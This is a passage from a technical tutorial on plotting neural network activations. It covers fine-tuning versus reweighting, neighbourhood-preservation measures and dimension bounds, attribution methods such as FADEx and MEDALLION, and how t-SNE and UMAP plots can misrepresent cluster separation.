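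The studies so far come close to this check. *DeepVA* looked at the unmoved images but did not score them. Han and colleagues scored all 300 images together, so their result includes the moved ones. When they separated open mouths from closed ones, they noted that two open-mouthed sharks they had not moved joined the other open-mouthed animals. If each shark had an even chance of landing on either side, both would land with the open-mouthed animals a quarter of the time. One of the animals they had dragged into that group was also a shark, so the two may have joined because they resembled it in some other way.

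The analyst can also shuffle the group labels among all the images and repeat the whole procedure, including the test on unmoved images. If the real grouping scores higher than all of 99 shuffled ones, a result that good would occur by chance about 1% of the time. At 25 seconds per fit, 99 shuffles take about 41 minutes. Shuffling only the moved images is a weaker test when there are few of them. Six images can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the real split would fit best one time in ten by chance. Neither *DeepVA* nor Han and colleagues report a comparison with shuffled groups.

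A grouping can pass both checks and still not reflect the concept the analyst intended. If most of the photographs of open mouths are close-ups, the weights may reflect the size of the head instead, and the unmoved images would then be grouped by head size too. The analyst can reduce this risk by balancing the groups on other properties, such as species, background and distance from the camera.

### Changing the network instead of the weights

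Reweighting works only if some set of dimension weights brings out the concept. Lin, Faust and North (2024), in *ImageSI*, removed this limit by fine-tuning ResNet-18, which means continuing to train its parameters. If $\theta$ stands for these parameters and $F_\theta(x_i)$ for the activation vector of image $x_i$, one version of their method minimises

$$\sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in M}} \left(\delta^*_{ij} - \|F_\theta(x_i) - F_\theta(x_j)\|\right)^2.$$

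This is the objective of inverse WMDS with unweighted distances, except that the program changes the network until its activation vectors fit the moved points. Another version uses triplets. For each moved image $a$, the program picks an image $p$ that the analyst placed nearby and an image $n$ that the analyst placed far away. It then trains the network to reduce

$$\max\left(d(a, p) - d(a, n) + \alpha,\; 0\right),$$

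where $d$ is the distance between two activation vectors. The loss reaches zero once $p$ is closer to $a$ than $n$ is by at least the margin $\alpha$. This version ignores the exact positions of the images and uses only the groups they form.

Lin and colleagues compared both versions of fine-tuning with reweighting on 40 photographs of sharks and snakes, ten for each combination of animal and open or closed mouth. Each mouth group was half sharks and half snakes, so sorting the images by species could not produce the requested grouping. A simulated analyst separated open mouths from closed ones, and the researchers averaged the scores over ten runs. On the same doubled silhouette, reweighting scored little or no higher than 0.3, however many images the simulated analyst moved. Both versions of fine-tuning kept improving as more images were moved and reached about 0.65. For a typical image,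 a score of 0.3 means that the other group is about 18% farther away than its own group, while 0.65 means about 48%.

The master's thesis *ImageSI* (Lin, 2024) reports scores for four tasks in which a person moved the images. The mouth task had 20 images, and the other three had 30 each.

| Task | Reweighting | Fine-tuning to distances | Fine-tuning with triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or closed mouth | 0.458 | 0.679 | 0.653 |
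| One horse, several horses, or a horse and a human | 0.302 | 0.667 | 0.890 |
| Maturity of edamame pods | 0.566 | 0.880 | 0.866 |
| Number of seeds per pod | 0.317 | 0.554 | 0.838 |

Fine-tuning scored higher in every task, but these scores are weak evidence of how well it places unmoved images. The user moved 16 of the 20 images in the mouth task and 24 of the 30 in the horse task. If the four unmoved images in the mouth task had been placed at random, all four would have landed on the correct side one time in 16. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters before its last layer, while the 16 moved images have only 120 distances between them, so fine-tuning can fit an arbitrary grouping even more easily than reweighting can.

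A higher score can also come with more mistakes. For the maturity of pods, fine-tuning to distances scored slightly higher than fine-tuning with triplets, but Lin counted four misplaced pods in the distance plot and one in the triplet plot.

A more basic problem with fine-tuning, for someone studying a trained network, is that the plot no longer shows that network. ImageSI removes the last layer of ResNet-18 and changes the parameters of the layers before it, so the same photograph produces a different activation vector. A clean separation of open and closed mouths shows that the network could learn the distinction from the images the analyst moved, but the original layer may not have arranged its inputs this way.

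Reweighting doesn't change the network, so a reweighted plot still starts from the original activations. But the plot's distances are only one of many sets of distances compatible with the same outputs, as explained in the second section.

The two methods also differ when the analyst asks a new question. Fine-tuning keeps the effects of earlier moves, which helps an analyst refine one grouping over several rounds. But Lin and colleagues warn that unrelated or contradictory moves may make the network's activations worse. With reweighting, an analyst can sort pods by maturity, then by number of seeds, and return to equal weights at any time.

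The idea of fine-tuning from moved points came from work on text. DeepSI, an earlier Virginia Tech system, uses the distances between moved documents to fine-tune the language model BERT. *NeuralSI* (Bian, Faust and North, 2023) describes a test of DeepSI on 62 articles about four risk factors for COVID-19: cancer, kidney disease, neurological disorders and smoking. The starting plot mixed all four topics. An analyst dragged three articles on each topic into a corner, and after one round of fine-tuning DeepSI placed all 62 articles in the correct clusters, including the 50 that the analyst hadn't moved.

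The articles were mixed together in the starting plot, and Bian and colleagues inferred that BERT could not distinguish them by risk factor before fine-tuning. But the plot had only two dimensions, while the activation vectors have 768. Twelve examples are very few for learning four medical topics, so BERT probably already represented much of what distinguishes the topics, and the plot did not show it.

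NeuralSI also replaces MDS with a small network layer that turns each activation vector into two coordinates. It trains this layer together with BERT, so it doesn't have to compute a new MDS plot after every round. On the same articles, the cancer and kidney disease clusters still overlapped slightly after one round, and the analyst had to move six more articles to separate them.

In a larger comparison on three collections of text, a simulated analyst moved three documents from each class in each of 200 rounds, far more moves in total than a person would make. DeepSI was slightly more accurate overall, and its lead was clearest on a specialised collection of papers about visualisation.

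To find out whether the original layer represents a concept, an analyst can train a linear probe on its unchanged activation vectors and test it on held-out images. If the probe can identify open mouths but reweighting can't separate them, the layer contains the information, and a likely reason for the failure is the limits of dimension weights, which can't, for example, isolate a combination of dimensions. If the probe fails too, the layer may have no linear representation of open mouths, or the analyst may have too few labelled images to find one.

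## False neighbours and missing neighbours

A false neighbour is a point drawn close to another although the two are far apart in the full space. The starting plot of the 62 medical articles probably had this error, mixing articles that the layer keeps apart. A missing neighbour is a point drawn far from one that it is close to in the full space. Reducing one kind of error in a projection often increases the other.

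### Squashing a sphere or cutting it open

To count these errors, an analyst needs a rule for what counts as close. Venna, Peltonen and colleagues (2010), in *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, define one neighbourhood in the full space and another on the plot, for example by choosing a radius in each. Let $P_i$ be the set of inputs close to input $i$ in the full space, and $Q_i$ the set close to it on the plot. The false neighbours of $i$ are in $Q_i$ but not in $P_i$, and its missing neighbours are in $P_i$ but not in $Q_i$. Two ratios from research on search engines summarise them:

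$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{|P_i \cap Q_i|}{|Q_i|}, \qquad \text{recall}_i = \frac{|P_i \cap Q_i|}{|P_i|}.$$

Suppose an image of a teapot has 20 neighbours in the full space and 25 on the plot, with 15 in common. The teapot then has 10 false neighbours and 5 missing ones, so the plot's precision for this image is 15/25, or 0.6, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75.

Venna and colleagues show the trade-off with points on the surface of a sphere. One of their plots squashes the sphere flat, which puts the front and the back on top of each other. For a point in the middle of the disc, about half of the drawn neighbours come from the opposite side, so precision is about 0.5. Recall stays high because squashing never increases a distance. Their other plot cuts the sphere open and folds it out, much as a world map puts Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges. A point beside the cut loses about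 half of its neighbours, but most of the points drawn near it are close to it on the sphere.

Which plot is better depends on what the analyst wants to do. Someone searching for more galaxies like a known gravitational lens loses candidates to missing neighbours. Someone who concludes that a network treats two photographs alike because they touch on the plot is at risk from false ones. Venna and colleagues therefore let the user set a cost for each kind of error. Their projection, NeRV, minimises a graded version of the total cost. It gives every input $j$ a probability $p_{j|i}$ of being picked as a neighbour of $i$ in the full space and a probability $q_{j|i}$ of being picked on the plot. The sum

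$$\sum_{j \ne i} p_{j|i} \log \frac{p_{j|i}}{q_{j|i}}$$

becomes large when a likely neighbour in the full space is an unlikely one on the plot, so it penalises missing neighbours. Swapping $p$ and $q$ penalises false neighbours instead. SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, is the special case in which only missing neighbours count.

Many researchers have published projections without measuring either error. A survey that Venna and colleagues cite covered 69 papers on dimension reduction from 2000 to 2006, and 28 of them offered only pictures as evidence of quality.

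### Trustworthiness and continuity

Analysts often fix the number of neighbours at some $k$ rather than fixing a radius. Every false neighbour among the $k$ nearest points on the plot then takes the place of a true one, so each point has as many missing neighbours as false ones, and precision equals recall. Trustworthiness and continuity, two measures of neighbourhood errors, can still differ because they weight each error by its size.

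Let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of $j$ among the full-space neighbours of $i$, with 1 for the nearest, and let $s_{ij}$ be its rank on the plot. For $n$ points, and $k$ less than half of $n$,

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i} \;\sum_{j:\; s_{ij} \le k < r_{ij}} (r_{ij} - k),$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i} \;\sum_{j:\; r_{ij} \le k < s_{ij}} (s_{ij} - k).$$

Trustworthiness, $T$, adds up a penalty for each false neighbour, which grows with the neighbour's true distance. Continuity, $C$, does the same for missing neighbours, using their distance in the plot. The fraction in front of the sums makes the worst possible score 0, and a plot without errors scores 1.

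With 10 points and $k = 2$, this fraction is $2/(20 \times 13) = 1/130$. Suppose the plot has only one false neighbour, which is actually the farthest of the nine other points, with rank 9. The penalty is $9 - 2 = 7$, and trustworthiness is $1 - 7/130$, or about 0.946. If the true neighbour that it displaced is now third on the plot, continuity is $1 - 1/130$, or about 0.992. Both scores look excellent, even though one of the affected point's two neighbours on the plot is the point farthest from it in the original data. For that point alone, trustworthiness is $1 - 7/13$, or about 0.46.

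Trustworthiness is an average over all $n$ points in a plot, so a single point can lower it by at most $1/n$, and bad neighbours around any one point affect the score less in larger plots. A plot of 1,000 images could score 0.95 even if 50 of them had the worst possible neighbours. If those 50 images are the network's mistakes, the score is almost useless for judging the part of the plot that the analyst cares about.

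The bottom of the scale is also misleading. If a program places 1,000 points at random, the expected trustworthiness for $k = 10$ is about 0.50, because a randomly chosen neighbour is on average about half as far down the ranking as the worst possible neighbours. A score of 0.75 is therefore halfway between a random plot and a perfect one.

The two measures also don't capture everything that a viewer notices. In the flat-sheet example from the third section, Ros and colleagues found that trustworthiness, like stress, gave nearly the same score to the perfect PCA plot and the t-SNE plot with false patterns. Small shifts of many points can open conspicuous gaps without displacing many neighbours, so Ros and colleagues proposed a separate measure for gaps, the Gap Index.

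Both scores also depend on which distance the analyst chooses. If three dimensions dominate the Euclidean distances in a layer of GPT-2, a plot of that layer can have a trustworthiness near 1 and still show little except those three dimensions.

### A neighbourhood that no plane can hold

The $\sqrt{n}$ bound on distances does not imply that a plot must misplace neighbours. For example, a program can easily keep the neighbour relations of the four equidistant images by drawing them on one spot if all four count as neighbours, or far apart if none do.

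Other arrangements are impossible to reproduce in two dimensions. Suppose one image has a value of 0 in every dimension of a layer, and six others each have a value of 1 in a different dimension and 0 elsewhere. Each of the six is 1 away from the first image and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, away from the other five. With a neighbourhood radius of 1.2, the first image has all six as neighbours, but no two of the six are neighbours of each other.

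Suppose six images are neighbours of a first image but not of each other. On a plane, two of the lines from the first image to the six must form an angle of at most 60 degrees. The side of a triangle opposite such an angle is never longer than the longer of the other two sides, so the plot draws two of the six images at least as close to each other as one of them is to the first. No threshold on plotted distance can then separate the neighbouring pairs from the others. A 512-dimensional layer has room for 512 such images around the first, while a plane has room for only five.

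Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions are necessary in general. They represent the data as a graph, with a link between every two inputs that are neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if some threshold $r$ exists such that

$$\delta_{ij} < r \;\text{ for linked inputs}, \qquad \delta_{ij} \ge \alpha r \;\text{ for all others}.$$

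If $\alpha$ is 1, a reader can recover the graph by joining every pair of points closer than $r$. If $\alpha$ is smaller, a plot may draw some non-neighbours closer together than some neighbours. The definition does not depend on any other differences in distance.

They prove that, for more than 82 points, all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of the possible graphs need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\ln n - 2\ln 2}{2\ln(8/\alpha)}.$$

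This bound applies to every kind of space, including curved ones. It grows with the number of points, so no fixed dimension is enough for all dataset sizes. For flat space and $\alpha = 1$, the required dimension is much higher, at least $n/15 - 1/4$ for nearly all graphs. Both bounds use the doubling dimension, which is based on how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. A plane has doubling dimension 3. The bound for flat space exceeds 3 from 49 points on, so nearly all graphs that large cannot be reproduced exactly in a plane.

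The result for "nearly all graphs" is weaker evidence about activations than it seems, because it gives every possible pattern of links equal weight. In a typical pattern, about half of all pairs are linked, so each of 1,000 images would have about 500 neighbours, chosen without regard to geometry. Snoeck and colleagues also cover graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and most of these still need more dimensions as the number of points grows. But with ten neighbours per point and $\alpha = 1$, their formula exceeds 3 only at about 52 million points. Some graphs, such as chains and rings, fit in a few dimensions at any size. For a plot of a few thousand images, the theorem is a reason to check for errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

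The difficulty remains even when the data form clear clusters. In a second set of proofs, the inputs fall into groups, and links are more common within groups than between them. The required dimension still grows with the number of points unless nearly every input in a group is a neighbour of every other. Even then, it grows if the plot must leave a margin between neighbours and non-neighbours ($\alpha > 1$). A plot can therefore show the right groups but the wrong neighbours within them.

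Preserving neighbours is a weaker requirement than preserving distances. A plot that keeps all distances to within a factor of $1/\alpha$ also preserves the neighbour graph, but a plot can preserve the graph without keeping distances that close, as the four equidistant images show. Snoeck and colleagues found it surprising that preserving neighbours can still require a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of $n$, as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. But their definition is strict, because a single misplaced pair counts as a failure. They leave open what share of neighbourhoods a two-dimensional plot can preserve.

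### When comparisons become coin tosses

*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) studies statements of the form "$i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$". Placing the points at random makes half of these statements true. The paper proves that, for every dimension $D$ of at least 240 and every margin $\varepsilon$, some set of statements can all be true in $D$ dimensions, but no arrangement of the points in $cD$ dimensions or fewer makes more than a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of them true. The constant $c$ is below 1 and shrinks roughly with $\varepsilon^2$.

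Another test used 1,000 random points on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. A program adjusted the points' positions in a lower dimension to satisfy as many of a million comparisons as possible. With 5% of the original dimensions, it satisfied roughly 72% of them, in line with the theory. A two-dimensional plot of a 512-dimensional layer has only 0.4% of the original dimensions, and the same rule of thumb gives about 56% of comparisons satisfied.

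Projections should work better on real activations than on these points, which have no structure to capture. Ordinary MDS got 86% of comparisons right on Damrich and Kobak's genetic data, although their comparisons were easier. The collapse is most relevant to layers where distances are nearly equal and the order of neighbours is mostly noise.

### Colouring the errors

An analyst can find bad regions by computing trustworthiness and continuity for each point and colouring the plot accordingly. *CheckViz* (Lespinats and Aupetit) combines both kinds of error in a two-dimensional colour scale. The colour at each place shows whether the projection has torn a neighbourhood apart there, pushed false neighbours into it, or done both. On the squashed sphere, the colour for false neighbours would cover nearly the whole disc, while on the opened sphere the colour for tears would appear along the cut.

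CheckViz colours the background around each point instead of the point itself, filling the region that is nearer to that point than to any other. The points can then show classes. According to Ros and colleagues, the inventors of CheckViz acknowledge two drawbacks. Isolated points have large regions, so their errors attract more attention than those of points in a crowd. Viewers may also mistake the colour of an empty area for a measurement of that area, when it describes only the nearest point.

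The colours show where errors occur but not which pairs of points they affect. To find those pairs, the analyst can select one point and highlight its nearest neighbours in the full space. If a teapot sits among mugs in the plot but its highlighted neighbours are teapots on the other side, the projection has misplaced it. If the highlighted points are the mugs around it, the layer itself places them close together.

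### FADEx and the stretching of neighbourhoods

Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, measure distortion around a point and also estimate which dimensions determine where it lies. Their method treats the projection as approximately linear within a small neighbourhood. For a point with activation vector $x$ and plot position $y$, it takes the nearest neighbours in the full space, usually about 10% of the data, and finds the matrix $J$ that best satisfies

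$$y_\ell - y \approx J\,(x_\ell - x)$$

for every neighbour $\ell$. Closer neighbours count more, and a penalty keeps the entries of $J$ from growing too large. If the data have more than 50 dimensions, the program first applies PCA to the neighbourhood and keeps 95% of its variance.

The singular value decomposition $J = U \Sigma V^{\top}$ then separates the map into directions and stretching factors. The largest factor, $\lambda_1$, is the most that $J$ stretches a small step in any direction. Meneses and colleagues use $\lambda_1$ as their distortion measure and call it SND. High SND points to missing neighbours. In a t-SNE plot of 5,000 handwritten digits, the full-space neighbours of a digit with high SND were scattered over the plot, while those of a digit with low SND stayed together.

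To validate SND, the paper compares it with a simpler ratio, the average plotted distance from a point to its full-space neighbours divided by the average full-space distance. The table gives the correlation between the two measures.

| Dataset | Dimensions | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Dermatology | 34 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
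| Musk | 166 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Isolet | 617 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The agreement is strong up to 34 dimensions and weaker from 166 up, where most network layers fall. Both measures use only a point's neighbours in the full space, so neither detects a distant point that lands beside it in the plot. For example, squashing the sphere drops one coordinate, so the largest stretching factor is 1 everywhere. SND would show almost no distortion, although about half of the points drawn near the centre of the disc come from the other side of the sphere. On the opened sphere, SND would be high along the cut.

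Meneses and colleagues interpret $\lambda_1$ values above 1 as stretching and values below 1 as shrinking. This interpretation has the same weakness as normalised stress, because doubling the size of a plot doubles every $\lambda_1$. The values are safer for comparing points within one plot.

The second output of FADEx is a score for each dimension $j$:

$$\phi_j = |v_{1j}\,x_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\,|v_{2j}\,x_j|,$$

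where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two full-space directions that $J$ carries onto the plane. To test the scores, the researchers removed the 15 top-scoring of 64 features from one class of handwritten digits. In both t-SNE and UMAP plots, the class lost much of its separation from the others. Removing the features that a competing method, LXDR, ranked highest changed the UMAP plot much less.

Because the score is multiplied by $x_j$, adding 10 to every value in one dimension changes that dimension's score, even though it changes no distances and t-SNE can draw the same plot. A dimension with an activation of 0 always scores 0, even if the lack of a response sets an image apart from its neighbours. Such zeros can occur in any layer that follows ReLU.

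Meneses and colleagues studied the same kind of data as in the ResNet-18 examples. They fine-tuned VGG16, an older image network, on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and used t-SNE to plot its 512 pooled activations for each image. For most images, the top-scoring dimensions responded to the animals' faces. For a cat that the plot placed among the dogs, the top-scoring dimensions responded to its legs, and a nearby dog also had high scores for leg features. Small clusters that mixed cats and dogs were photographs with fences and wire grids.

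Meneses and colleagues say the fence clusters appeared because t-SNE gave priority to fences over animals. But images of a cat and a dog behind similar fences may have similar activation vectors. They would then be true neighbours, and the plot would correctly show that the network responds strongly to fences. The analyst has to check the distance between such points in the full activation space, because different labels alone don't make them false neighbours.

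### MEDALLION and the errors of a copied plot

*MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) also attributes plot positions to input dimensions, but it does so by training a neural network to predict each input's position in a finished plot from its full vector $x_i$. This makes it possible to apply standard methods for explaining neural networks. One of them, integrated gradients, moves step by step from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how much each dimension shifts the plot position along the way.

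The copy alone does not measure distortion. For that, Jung and colleagues use a method that Chang, Zikry and Allen introduced in *MEDAL* (2026). It trains a second network, $g$, to recover the full vector from the two plot coordinates, and colours each point by the error

$$\|x_i - g(y_i)\|^2.$$

False neighbours increase this error. If two inputs at a distance $d$ share a position on the plot, $g$ has to return the same vector for both, and their two errors add up to at least $d^2/2$. Points from opposite sides of the squashed sphere therefore have large errors. Missing neighbours need not produce any error, because $g$ can return nearly the same vector from two distant places. It could map the opened sphere back to a closed one with almost no error, so the error would not reveal the cut. Reconstruction error and SND thus tend to detect opposite failures. A large reconstruction error can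 also come from noise that two coordinates cannot encode, even if all the neighbours are correct.

In a t-SNE plot of handwritten digits, the method picked out two images of a 1 that lay near the 2s, and $g$ reconstructed both as a 2. The attributions showed which pixels had moved them there. Jung and colleagues also compared their attributions for each digit with those from two classifiers trained on the labels. The correlations were 0.38 and 0.36 for the copying network alone, and 0.34 and 0.29 when it and $g$ were trained together. The correlations for two earlier methods were between −0.02 and 0.11.

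These correlations are indirect evidence, because the classifiers' attributions reflect what distinguishes one digit from another, while t-SNE was run without the labels. Jung and colleagues add that a network can reproduce every position on a plot without relying on the same dimensions as the original projection. They tested MEDALLION on pixels and gene activity, so its performance on neural network activations is unknown.

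## Apparent clusters and the gaps between them

A t-SNE plot of a trained classifier's activations usually shows compact clusters with wide gaps between them. A wide gap is very weak evidence that the network separates two classes strongly in the full space, because t-SNE uses only the differences between squared distances and rescales them around every point.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

t-SNE first converts full-space distances into affinities, which express how likely each input is to be a neighbour of another. The affinity of input $i$ for input $j$ is

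$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. The program sets a separate width for each input so that its affinities have the perplexity the analyst chose. At a perplexity of 30, an input's affinities are about as spread out as they would be over 30 equally likely neighbours. Inputs in crowded regions get small widths and isolated inputs get large ones, so clusters tend to look equally dense on the plot.

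The program then combines the two directions into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ inputs. On the plot, it computes affinities from the plotted distances with a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\delta_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} (1+\delta_{kl}^2)^{-1}}.$$

This function falls off slowly, so two points must be far apart on the plot to have a low affinity. Starting from some initial layout, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce

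$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

which is zero when the two sets of affinities match. The full-space distances affect the plot only through the affinities $p_{ij}$.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Suppose every squared distance grows by the same constant $C$. The affinities become

$$\frac{\exp(-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2)} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)} = p_{j|i}.$$

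The constant cancels for every value of $\sigma_i$, so the search for the right perplexity also ends at the same widths.

For example, an image might have two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, so the second is twice as far away. With $\sigma_i = 1$, their affinities are 0.82 and 0.18. If $C$ is 100, the squared distances become 101 and 104. The second neighbour is now only about 1.5% farther away than the first, but the affinities are unchanged.

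Such data can exist for any $C$. The analyst could add one dimension for each image, in which that image has the value $\sqrt{C/2}$ and all others have 0. Any two images then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new dimensions, which adds exactly $C$ to their squared distance.

A t-SNE plot can show the same two clusters whether the groups are well or barely separated in the full space. For example, 100 images might form two groups of 50, with a squared distance of 1 within a group and 4 between groups. At a perplexity of 60, the best plot places each group at a single point, with the two points about 4.2 apart, and matches all the affinities exactly. The best plot is the same if the squared distances are 101 and 104. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015 in the full space but is 1, its maximum, on both plots. With the same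 data, raising the perplexity to 80 narrows the gap on the plot to about 1.8.

This insensitivity is useful when the constant comes from noise. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which has little effect on t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed. MDS, by contrast, reduced Damrich and Kobak's noisy clusters to a disc.

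Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points does not change a t-SNE plot, which can mislead readers when the constant reflects real differences. If a network records hundreds of individual details about each photograph, two teapots may be almost as far apart as a teapot and a mug. A t-SNE plot can still show teapots and mugs as two separate clusters, which hides how little the class contributes to the distances.

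### An impostor with the same plot

Bergam and colleagues proved that this problem affects every data set with clusters. For any such data set, they can construct an impostor data set whose silhouette score is any chosen fraction, above zero, of the original's. At every perplexity, t-SNE can converge to exactly the same layouts for both data sets.

One impostor dataset is made from PBMC3k, a standard set of gene activity measurements, using a version with 2,638 cells and 50 dimensions. The method scales down all squared distances so that the largest equals a small number $\varepsilon$, then adds 1 to each. Classical MDS, run in as many dimensions as necessary, turns the new distances back into coordinates. All squared distances in the impostor lie between 1 and $1+\varepsilon$, so its clusters barely stand out, but its t-SNE plot is nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

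Distances between data points are often almost equal in many dimensions. However small $\varepsilon$ is, t-SNE can produce each of its possible plots from some data set whose squared distances all lie between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and obtained very different plots.

These changes were chosen deliberately, and random changes would be very unlikely to produce any particular picture. The result shows that small differences in distance can determine the whole plot. When a layer's distances are nearly equal after standardising, an analyst therefore needs to check whether the remaining differences are reproducible, for example by seeing whether two separate samples of images give the same clusters.

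Analysts often reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance. PCA can discard much of a constant that is spread thinly over many dimensions. But in tests with 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, data with very different cluster strengths still gave similar plots after PCA.

### One added point and hidden outliers

Adding a single point can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. When they added one point at the average of the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, but the PCA plot barely changed. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

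This happens because the average of high-dimensional data lies unusually close to every point. If the values are independent with a variance of 1, two points are typically about 63 ($\sqrt{4{,}000}$) apart, but each is only about 45 ($\sqrt{2{,}000}$) from the average. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others. At a perplexity of 30, and ignoring the gap between the clusters, it would account for slightly more than half of each point's total affinity, leaving much less for points in the same cluster.

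The researchers repeated the attack on real activation vectors, using RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into 1,024-dimensional vectors. They added 220 artificial points, each made by averaging a cluster centre with ten random articles. The silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE plot fell by half. Real inputs are unlikely to lie in positions that distort a plot this much, but an analyst can check for the problem by counting how often each input appears among the nearest neighbours of others. If an input appears in hundreds of these neighbour lists, it is worth plotting the data again without it.

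With extreme outliers, t-SNE does the opposite and hides them. When the researchers added 1,100 distant points to the BBC articles, the topics stayed as clearly separated as before. Every input's affinities add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so some points always pull an outlier towards them.

Bergam and colleagues measured how far an outlier stands apart by dividing the width of the empty band between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in a large t-SNE plot, whatever the data. In practice it seldom passed 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. A token with massive activations, which PCA would draw far from the others, could likewise end up beside ordinary tokens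 in a t-SNE plot.

### What a t-SNE plot still preserves

Adding a constant to all squared distances does not change their order, so each point in the impostor of PBMC3k has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. The impostor's clusters therefore group points that are closer to each other than to the rest, even if only by a tiny margin.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are round and far enough apart in the full space. But weakly separated clusters can give the same plot, so a gap between clusters in the plot does not show that they are far apart in the full space.

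Data can have clusters even when a plot shows none. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2021), who found real data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those data sets did not meet the separation conditions that the guarantees require.

t-SNE can also arrange whole clusters misleadingly. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, warn that simple uses of t-SNE often represent global structure badly, and they recommend starting from a PCA layout, among other changes. A better starting layout can put related clusters on the same side of the plot, but the affinities still contain no information about the constant.

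### Whether UMAP has the same blind spot

UMAP also computes affinities around each point, but only for its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has an affinity of 1. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the affinities add up to $\log_2 k$, then merges the two directions into one link of strength $v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$.

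On the plot, the strength of a link is $w_{ij} = 1/(1 + a\,\delta_{ij}^{2b})$. With the default settings, $a$ is about 1.93 and $b$ about 0.79, and setting both to 1 gives the curve that t-SNE uses. UMAP looks for a layout that reduces

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \left[ v_{ij} \log \frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}} \right].$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

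Subtracting $\rho_i$ makes UMAP's affinities exactly invariant to a constant added to the plain distances, because $(d_{ij} + c) - (\rho_i + c) = d_{ij} - \rho_i$. A constant added to the squared distances does not cancel exactly. Instead, the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{d_{ij}^2 + C} - \sqrt{\rho_i^2 + C} \approx \frac{d_{ij}^2 - \rho_i^2}{2\sqrt{C}}$$

when $C$ is large. The factor $1/(2\sqrt{C})$ is the same for every neighbour, so $\sigma_i$ shrinks to compensate. UMAP ends up with the affinities it would have computed from squared distances instead of plain ones.

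If a point has three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and $k = 3$, UMAP gives them affinities of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Adding 100 to each squared distance leaves the farthest neighbour only about 4% farther away than the nearest, but the affinities change only slightly, to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. UMAP is therefore nearly as insensitive as t-SNE to a constant added to every squared distance. The definition in *UMAP* uses the plain distance $d_{ij}$. *ActUp* (2023) writes $d_{ij}^2$ instead, which could suggest that the constant cancels completely.

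Experiments are consistent with this calculation. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on PBMC3k and its impostor, both plots showed the same kind of clusters in different positions. UMAP was also unstable on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point changed the plot less than it did in t-SNE, although adding several could change the shape of the clusters considerably. UMAP often placed distant outliers deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

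*When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) describes UMAP as zooming in on whatever variation remains when distances are nearly equal. This helps if a point's nearest neighbour really is closer than its tenth, but if the differences come from noise, UMAP enlarges the noise.

### Clusters that change from run to run

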